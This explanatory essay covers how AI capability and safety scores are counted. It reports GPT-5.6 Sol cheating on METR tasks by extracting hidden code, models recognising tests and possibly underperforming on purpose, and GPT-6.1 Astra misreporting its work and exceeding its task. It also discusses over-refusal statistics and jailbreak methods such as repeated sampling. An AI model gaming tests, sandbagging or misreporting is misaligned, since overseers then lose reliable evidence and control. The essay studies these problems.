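An evaluator who catches the cheating still has to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR reports a system's ability as a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to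 a day.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may also have affected how often Sol cheated.

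METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because few attempts at the longest tasks remained. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

To see why the choice matters so much, suppose a system attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three legitimately, cheats on four and fails three.

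| How the evaluator treats cheating | Successes | Attempts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Leave it out | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| As success | 7 | 10 | 70% |

The system's time horizon is below 20 hours under the first rule, exactly 20 under the second and above 20 under the third. If cheating is common on the longest tasks, the third rule may leave no tasks long enough for the success rate to fall to half. The evaluator then has to guess the task length at which it would, so the estimate can reach 270 hours even though no task in the test takes more than a day.

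The first rule assumes that a system that cheated could not have solved the task honestly, and the third assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the system would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. Cursor's figures suggest that the first assumption can be much too harsh, although METR's longest tasks may be harder than SWE-bench Pro's. Apart from accuracy, the usual rule has the advantage of giving developers no reason to want their systems to cheat. Cheating that METR fails to notice counts as success under all three rules. METR saw Sol reason about being in an evaluation, so a later drop in detected cheating might only mean that systems had become better at hiding it.

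METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems. OpenAI supplied some of those results, and its lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR says both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

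### Code that passes the tests but that nobody would use

A system can pass every test without cheating and still write code that a project would reject. Open-source projects have maintainers, programmers who decide which changes to accept, or "merge". METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 repairs by AI systems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

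METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%, so their decisions were stricter or less consistent than the original decisions. To allow for this, METR divided each system's acceptance rate by 68%. A system whose repairs the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%.

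After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still, on average, about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a programmer could fix quickly. Others broke something else or did not properly solve the problem, so the tests had missed serious faults.

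This gap can appear without any cheating. The count of solved tasks is a poor indicator, like the health inspector's count of inspections, because the tests cover only part of what maintainers want. The comparison also put the AI systems at a disadvantage, since they had a single attempt, while a human programmer can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the problems. The newest system in the study dates from September 2025, so the results may not apply to later ones.

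The adjusted acceptance rate seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate. This would matter to anyone who forecasts from benchmark scores, but the evidence is weak. When METR looked only at systems that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

METR also had the maintainers review some repairs that had failed the tests. These repairs covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid repair for only one of them. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests much more often, but it looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, and METR's check was small. Together, the results suggest that unfair tests are uncommon on most tasks and concentrated among the hardest, where the leading systems now compete.

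### How much of the progress is real?

Copying cannot explain most of the rise on SWE-bench Pro. The best score was 23.3% at the start of the eight months that OpenAI describes, and Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 73.0% in Cursor's tests with the known ways of copying answers blocked. The gain of 50 points is approximate because the test conditions differed. If the earlier systems also copied some answers, the real improvement would be larger. It would be smaller if newer systems had memorized more of the fixes during training, which is possible, but OpenAI found little sign of this in SWE-bench Pro.

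Progress on many benchmarks at once is better evidence of improved ability than progress on one. A better programmer should do better on all of them, whereas a leaked answer helps with only one. This is why Poolside became suspicious when only one score jumped, and why Kentucky's results could be checked against a federal test. Progress on many benchmarks is weaker evidence when they share a flaw. Several of the benchmarks that BenchJack attacked let the AI system interfere with its own scoring, and a system that had learned to exploit this could improve on all of them. Agreement between benchmarks is the strongest evidence when they use different kinds of task and different scoring methods.

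Models can't solve new tasks by remembering the answers, at least for a time. DeepSWE, a recent benchmark from Datacurve, has 113 problems in five programming languages. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, human experts checked the problems, which come from private code so that the solutions are less likely to be in anyone's training data. The descriptions are brief and allow many solutions, which should make it harder to pass by reproducing one fix. Artificial Analysis now uses DeepSWE in place of SWE-bench Pro. DeepSWE's protection against memorized answers will weaken if the problems leak or developers begin to train on similar ones.

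Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system produced Lean proofs that passed this check for three of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have learned their solutions in advance, and a proof that only looked convincing would have failed. AlphaProof sometimes needed days for a problem, far longer than the contestants had. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and a mistake in translation could still add a false success to the count, because a computer will accept a valid proof of a mistranslated, easier problem.

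## AI safety tests that count passes and refusals

AI companies also publish safety scores, such as the share of harmful requests that a system refuses. A company benefits from a good score because it reassures customers and regulators.

To produce a score, testers collect prompts, such as requests for help with a phishing email, and send each one to the AI system a fixed number of times. They then have the answers rated by a person, by another AI system, or by checking for phrases that usually appear in refusals. If the ratings are numerical, the testers choose a cutoff above which an answer counts as harmful. They then turn the results into a percentage. Each of these choices can change the percentage even when the AI system stays the same.

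Many tests use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a system to answer a request it would normally refuse, such as presenting the request as part of a story. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge scores as having produced harmful output. In most studies, sending the same request many times counts as one attempt. If testers send a request 50 times and get one harmful answer, they count the attempt as a success and ignore the other 49 answers.

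### More tries, more successes

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 98% chance in 392 tries.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which varies the settings a system uses to generate text, succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the 89% was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the 31% on a single answer. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The new method may still be better, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

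Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests, with no jailbreak, to a small version of Llama 2. They sent each one 50 times, with a setting that makes answers vary a great deal, and got at least one answer that their judge considered harmful for 83% of the requests. Repeating the requests did nearly as well as the best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study, which succeeded on 88% against the same model, although that study used a different judge.

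The success rate on a single try does not predict the success rate over many tries. Suppose one system answers each of 100 requests harmfully 1% of the time, while another always answers one of the requests harmfully and never the other 99. Both have a single-try rate of 1%. After 100 tries at each request, the first system is expected to have answered 63% of the requests harmfully at least once, and the second still only 1%.

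Which number matters depends on the threat. The result of a single try is a fair guide to what happens when an ordinary user asks something once, but an attacker can automate repeated attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its most capable models, includes both single-attempt and repeated-attempt results. In tests with attackers that adapt to the model's answers, OpenAI counts a success for the model only if it withstands every attempt. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, OpenAI reports the model's average success rate per query. This rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so failures became 18 times rarer. If every query were independent and equally risky, an attacker with 100 tries would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once before the improvement and a 19% chance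 after it.

### What the judge counts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three openly available models, using the same 50 requests and three different judges. One attack translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and then translated the answers back into English. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0%). An AI judge, which also considered how specific and convincing the answers were, counted four (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight with the refusal-phrase judge and last with the AI judge.

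The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase list counts such an answer as a breach of the model's safeguards because it contains no refusal, even though it gives no help.

Using a stricter judge does not always make the count more accurate, because judges disagree in both directions. For an attack that uses nested science fiction stories, a classifier trained on human preferences found no successes, while the AI judge put the success rate at 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human verdicts on individual answers, so they could not tell which judge was right.

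The cutoff also matters. In the published scoring method that the AI judge followed, an answer that is not a refusal gets marks from 1 to 5 for specificity, s, and for convincingness, c. Its score is

(s + c − 2) / 8

and it counts as a success if the score is above 0.5. An answer with two 3s scores exactly 0.5 and does not count. If the rule were "0.5 or above", every such middling answer would become a breach.

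A judge's mistakes affect the attack success rate in the same way that missed crimes and false entries affect a crime count. Let a be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of those that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts. With one try per request, the expected rate is

ta + f(1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both answer harmfully half the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's answers, yet one system's measured rate of harmful answers is 46% and the other's is 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge labels as harmful 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. In a similar case in practice, researchers noticed that their judges often mislabelled one of the ways Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered safely as harmful, but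 rarely made this mistake with other models.

Repeating a request gives a judge more chances to make these mistakes. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as breaches has a 63% chance of finding at least one "breach" in 100 answers from a safe system. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times each. The phrase list counted at least one success for every request, and the AI judge did so for half of them, though some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. In the main experiment, no judge had counted a success for any of these requests against Llama 2. Asking repeatedly probably exposed some real weaknesses, but the percentage also includes the judge's errors.

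Safety tests can also include prompts that don't belong in them. One well-known set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Its creators reported attack success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models, and took this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten political requests would clearly break those rules.

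Attack success rates from different companies are seldom comparable, because organisations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use, as Ulurmak and Kurban found in their survey. For a fair comparison, one tester must send the same requests to both systems the same number of times, and must have checked the judge's accuracy on each system's answers separately.

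### Refusing harmless requests

A system that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Testers can detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, only if they include harmless requests too. The table gives an invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Score on harmful requests alone | Correct responses out of 200 |
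|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Cautious | 99 | 40 | 99% | 159 |
| Discriminating | 95 | 2 | 95% | 193 |

The last two columns rank the systems in opposite orders. The total isn't a perfect guide either, because one of the five harmful requests that the discriminating system answered might matter more than all the needless refusals.

In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. The next year Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, a set of about 80,000 such prompts. They found that the models that refused harmful requests most often also tended to refuse harmless ones most often, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, so a high safety score at that time was often a sign of indiscriminate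 caution.

Developers have a commercial reason to limit over-refusal, since customers leave a product that often refuses their requests. OpenAI now reports both unsafe answers and over-refusals. It also scores whether an answer is safe instead of whether it is a refusal, so a model can pass by helping with the harmless part of a request. By OpenAI's figures, Astra was better than its predecessors at handling harmful requests safely and at answering harmless ones.

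Refusals can also distort tests of dangerous ability, such as whether a system could help someone make a biological weapon, because a system that refuses the questions looks less capable than it is. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's solution, which is to count refusals as correct answers and treat the result as an upper limit. The essay suggests that this accounts for the few large rises in Astra's scores. The same behaviour can therefore make a model look safer in one part of a report and more dangerous in another. Both ways of counting refusals are defensible, but readers need to know how many refusals each score includes.

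### What a clean sheet proves

If a system passes all of 1,000 independent safety tests, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 0.3%. A system with a true failure rate of p would pass them all with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. For any large number of tests, n, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

If people use the system 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show that. To bring the bound down to ten failures a day, the testers would need to run three million tests without a failure.

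OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Even if Astra's result came from only 100 trials, it would be a convincing improvement on that test, because the upper bound on Astra's true rate would be about 3%. But 3% would still be a lot for a model that handles millions of tasks.

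The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use, which they rarely are. OpenAI built its main set of safety prompts around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also tests the model without the additional safeguards in the finished product. Both choices tend to make the published failure rate higher than the rate customers experience. However, the published rate can also be too low, because a fixed set of prompts does not include attacks invented later.

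Choosing prompts that defeated earlier models also favours the newest one. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and 20 of those prompts defeat both. If the testers keep only the 100 prompts that defeated the older model, it scores 0% and the newer one scores 80%. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has a similar bias, since the programs that wrote the prompts had instructions to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower. It tried to make the test a fairer measure of general robustness by taking half of the prompts from an attacking program that had not contributed to Astra's training.

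Results can even reverse with a different set of cases. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI's test also measured whether models kept to authorised targets, but it ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results could be right, but someone who had seen only the 0% from OpenAI's test would have expected Astra to do well in the British one.

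### Systems that recognise a test

A safety test is also unrepresentative if the AI system recognises that it is being tested, or behaves as if it does. This is called evaluation awareness. Tests often contain clues, such as an obviously invented company or a password left in a convenient place.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models about 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a group of people achieved 92%. This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

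Two experiments later that year suggest that models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported that in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model said it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that they associated with this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made o3 reason more often about being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning made covert rule-breaking less likely, so part of the fall may not carry over to real use.

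Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 4% of the time otherwise. If it recognises half of the tests, its failure rate is 2%. If its successor recognises 90%, the rate drops to 0.4%, and the developer can report an 80% reduction in failures even though customers will see no change. A result of zero failures also becomes much weaker evidence. If the successor recognised 900 of 1,000 tests, only the other 100 would measure its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound on its ordinary failure rate would be 3%.

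OpenAI looks for "metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical forum post, examines a test in which OpenAI planted a second, forbidden answer near some very hard hacking problems. Astra never tried to take that answer, but it reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it in at least half of the cases. This may be the test that produced the 0% result. The post does not prove that Astra would have taken the answer without this reasoning. Six days after publishing its report on Astra, OpenAI added that the absence of failures did not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

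A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so a count of remarks about being tested also depends on how often the model writes down what it recognises. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the count falls in a later model, either the model recognises fewer tests or it mentions them less often.

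The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test of dangerous ability could also deliberately do badly in it. OpenAI's tests of biological ability at one level showed a slight decline, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but the two sets of tests may have measured different skills.

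Recognising a simulation may worsen a model's safety score, because the model might attack more freely if it realises nobody can get hurt. This could have raised Astra's attack rate in the British test.

### Safety scores that track general ability

In 2024 Ren and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They gave dozens of models ordinary ability tests, combined the results into one capability score per model, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions and had a correlation of about 0.8. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks showed no such pattern, and on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe.

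The researchers called the resulting danger "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary progress in ability as progress in safety. Suppose a company trains a larger model and its truthfulness score rises from 60 to 70. The new model may repeat fewer falsehoods, which is good for its users, but the score is no evidence that the company did any safety work. It also doesn't measure the new risks that come with greater ability.

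Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks check this correlation and prefer tests on which scores do not rise with ability alone. Two years later, Ulurmak and Kurban still described the relationship between capability and resistance to attack as poorly understood. They proposed reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's disclosures separately, because in a single combined score a strength in one can hide a weakness in another.

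### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only known risks defined in advance, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on a pass rate or similar measure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. About two-thirds tested single exchanges, although people often talk to these systems at length. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact numbers as indicative.

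Their ten proposals borrow from safety engineering and the theory of measurement. Designers should list the risks that a benchmark leaves out, which only about a third do now, and search for unexpected failures as well as known ones. They should grade severity, state the uncertainty in their results, record the exact version of everything they test, and take prompts from real use where privacy allows. Yu and colleagues also suggest weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request:

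weighted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. The last column of the table follows from the formula. The paper's printed values for violence and sexual content do not match the formula, and they put those two categories in the wrong order.

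| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The refusal rate is lowest for violence, but users would get about six times as many answers to sexual requests as to violent ones. This helps someone decide which failures to fix, though the calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts. The calculation also needs a measure of severity, because one answer that encourages a suicide may do more harm than thousands of sexual stories.

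Weighting by exposure can also change what a result measures. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimated that the OpenAI model's potential harm was about 14 times as great, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate is useful to a health official, but the equal failure rates are more useful to a parent choosing between the two models.

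The reviewers also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin. That makes sense for a test of easy, familiar prompts, but not for one like OpenAI's, whose prompts are much harder than ordinary ones.

### A report card for companies

Some scorecards grade companies rather than their AI systems. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five grades in the D range.

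Many of the indicators concern what a company has published, promised or told the institute in a questionnaire. They include its plans for handling dangerous capabilities, its policy on whistleblowers and its willingness to share information. Test results matter mainly in the "current harms" area, which uses public benchmarks from Stanford University and others. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing a better document without changing how its models behave. Disclosure is useful because outsiders can check a company only if they know what it claims to do, but it does not measure how safe a product is.

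Expert graders can mark down a document with no substance that would pass a checklist, which makes the index harder to manipulate than a simple count. However, other experts might give different grades. Comparisons over time are also uncertain. OpenAI rose from a C in July 2025 to a C+ in December, but the institute changed the list of indicators between those dates, from 33 to 35. The grades are still unflattering to the industry in at least one area, as no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI systems far more capable than today's.

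### The release that OpenAI called off

Safety tests matter most when a bad result stops a company from doing something profitable. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not name. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

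The decision was costly, because OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers and had a developer conference the next day. It also shows that the company's tests could still produce a bad result. A developer that wanted only a good score could have dropped the two evaluations or lowered the passing threshold, and few outsiders would have known. According to Mint, the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers would have liked the improvement, but OpenAI gave the safety results more weight.

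OpenAI nevertheless chose the tests, set the pass mark and decided whether the model had passed. Outsiders cannot tell how far below the pass mark the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have done the same if the model had been a bigger commercial advance. The company was also under unusual scrutiny after several of its models had broken into other organisations' systems, which raised the stakes of releasing an unsafe model.

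Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which means acting as its developers and users intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses. Honest reporting was one of the two points on which GPT-6.1 had failed, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on at least one measure of honest reporting. The lapse may have been milder than GPT-6.1's, or the new safeguards may have made up for it. An outsider could judge this only if OpenAI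 published both models' results on the same tests, along with the passing threshold it had set beforehand.

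## Counts of flagged cases

A flag is a mark that a person or an automatic monitor places on a case because it may be harmful or illegal. Banks flag payments that might be money laundering, and AI developers flag conversations in which a user seems to want help with a crime. More flags can mean that there is more harm, that the monitor has improved, or that someone has lowered the cutoff for treating a case as suspicious. If a developer reports half as many flags as last year, people may be misusing its product half as often, its monitor may be missing more of the misuse, or someone may have raised the cutoff.

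### From flags to real cases

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and specificity is the share of good cases that it leaves alone. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are bad. Together they determine the flag rate, which is the number of flags divided by the number of cases checked:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

This is the same calculation as the one for a judge's errors in AI safety tests. Rogan and Gladen, who were writing about screening for disease, warned in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. Their correction solves the equation for prevalence:

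prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an AI developer checks a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and then replaces its monitor with one that flags less.

| Monitor | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Total flags | Flags that are correct | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (80% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 | 7% | 200 |
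| New (60% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity) | 600 | 4,995 | 5,595 | 11% | 400 |

Flags fall by 48%, although users misuse the product as much as before and the monitor misses twice as many harmful conversations. The developer could truthfully announce that flags had almost halved and that a larger share of them were correct. Most flags are wrong under both monitors, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 999 to one.

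The correction gives the right answer of 1,000 harmful conversations for both monitors, but only if the developer knows each monitor's specificity very precisely. If the developer thought the old monitor's specificity was 99.1% instead of 99%, it would estimate about 2,260 harmful conversations, and at 98.9% the estimate would be below zero. The correction also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because the monitor then flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate, and the number of flags doesn't depend on prevalence.

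### Banks that report too much

People flag too many cases when the law punishes them for staying silent but not for raising false alarms. American banks must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when a customer's transactions look like money laundering. Regulators can fine a bank for missing a case, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

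The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled a bank in this position. The bank checks each transaction, but its information is imperfect, so even a transaction that looks innocent has some chance, q, of being money laundering. If the bank does not report it, there is a chance, i, that investigators will uncover the laundering anyway and impose a fine, F. A report costs the bank c. It therefore gains by reporting an innocent-looking transaction whenever

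q × i × F > c

Suppose q is one in 1,000, i is 5% and a report costs $50. Once the fine exceeds $1 million, the bank does best to report every transaction. Investigators then learn nothing from the reports, because the bank has not marked any transaction as more suspicious than the rest. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In his model, raising the fine from a low level first increases successful prosecutions, because the bank starts to monitor its customers. If the fine goes too high, prosecutions fall back to the level they would be at without any reports.

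Takáts recommends lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, which would raise c. He also argues that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators then search harder. Their searching already increases the fine a bank can expect, so also raising the fine may lead the bank to report everything. The United States raised fines instead after the attacks of September 2001.

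Takáts cites evidence that he calls scattered. FinCEN's fines for missing reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004 and banks filed many more reports, but prosecutions for money laundering had peaked in 1999. The evidence depends on his assumption that the amount of laundering stayed about the same, and prosecutors may also have turned to other crimes after 2001.

Italian data suggest that pressure can produce useful reports too. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examined how banks' reporting changed when the authorities inspected them. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities then took some action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure helps and only excessive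 pressure does harm.

American banks and other businesses filed 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It is hard to tell how many helped anyone. In 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one financial filing in 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the tax authorities opened, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing. The larger figure is weak evidence that the filings were useful, partly because it also counts suspects who appeared only in the routine forms that banks must submit for cash transactions above $10,000. Banks submitted 21.5 million of these forms in 2025, so many suspects would have appeared in one anyway.

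FinCEN also reports survey answers from about 1,400 investigators and other users of its search tool, 91% of whom considered the data valuable. It warns that the low response rate may limit what the results can show. These figures are not enough to calculate what share of the 4.8 million reports investigators ever used.

JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* describes guidance from October 2025 in which FinCEN and the banking regulators tried to reduce unnecessary reports. Banks that follow it will file fewer reports, so the count may soon fall even if criminals launder as much money as before.

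### Reports of child abuse material

American technology companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, but the drop does not show that abuse became less common. Yiota Souras of NCMEC told a House committee that the organisation had expected the drop because Meta, the largest source of reports, had begun to combine reports about the same viral image or video.

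Other parts of the count grew because the law changed. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which required companies to report child sex trafficking and adults who approach children online. Until then, NCMEC's CyberTipline had mostly received images. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a 158% rise in reports of online approaches and a 323% rise in reports of trafficking. NCMEC believes the new trafficking figure is more realistic than the old one. If so, much of the increase in trafficking reports consists of cases that companies previously didn't report.

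The largest batch of false flags came from Amazon. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. Its software compared each one with a database of known abuse material, and Amazon reported 1,098,047 matches to NCMEC. People later reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376. The other 1,093,671 (99.6%) were false, and Amazon withdrew those reports.

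The software's specificity was nevertheless very high. If "billions" means at least two billion, it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless file in 1,800. Nearly all its flags were wrong because abuse material was so rare in the data. Amazon had also chosen a low cutoff so that the software would miss as little as possible. That made sense for cleaning the training data, where losing a million harmless files out of billions does almost no harm, but much less for reports to an organisation that alerts the police. Amazon could have had people check the matches before sending them.

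Investigators could not use any of these reports, according to The Record. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Found High Volume Of Child Sex Abuse Material* reports that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, the company had obtained the data from outside sources and did not have details of its origin that could help investigators. NCMEC complained that the reports included neither the file nor its digital fingerprint, so NCMEC's staff could not have discovered the errors themselves.

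The reports also misled the public about AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the mistake to a checkbox marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. Some companies ticked it when a user had generated an illegal image, while Amazon ticked it when it found a match in its training data. NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025, and the New York Times presented them as a flood of AI-generated material. About 380,000 came from Amazon, which said none of them involved AI-generated images. The misunderstanding lasted about six months and was repeated in a Senate press release.

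Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's figures for the full year suggest that reports increased considerably. Even without Amazon's matches, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports of offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material, compared with 67,000 AI-related reports of every kind in 2024. But it counts only a little over 7,000 reports of users who had generated or possessed the material, so most of the 182,000 seem to concern attempts. The count therefore rises when an AI company's safeguards block an attempt and the company reports it.

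NCMEC's published totals for 2025 still include the reports that Amazon withdrew. The overall total rose by about 800,000 that year, to 21.3 million, but it would have fallen without the 1.1 million reports from Amazon's scan.

### What the police can use

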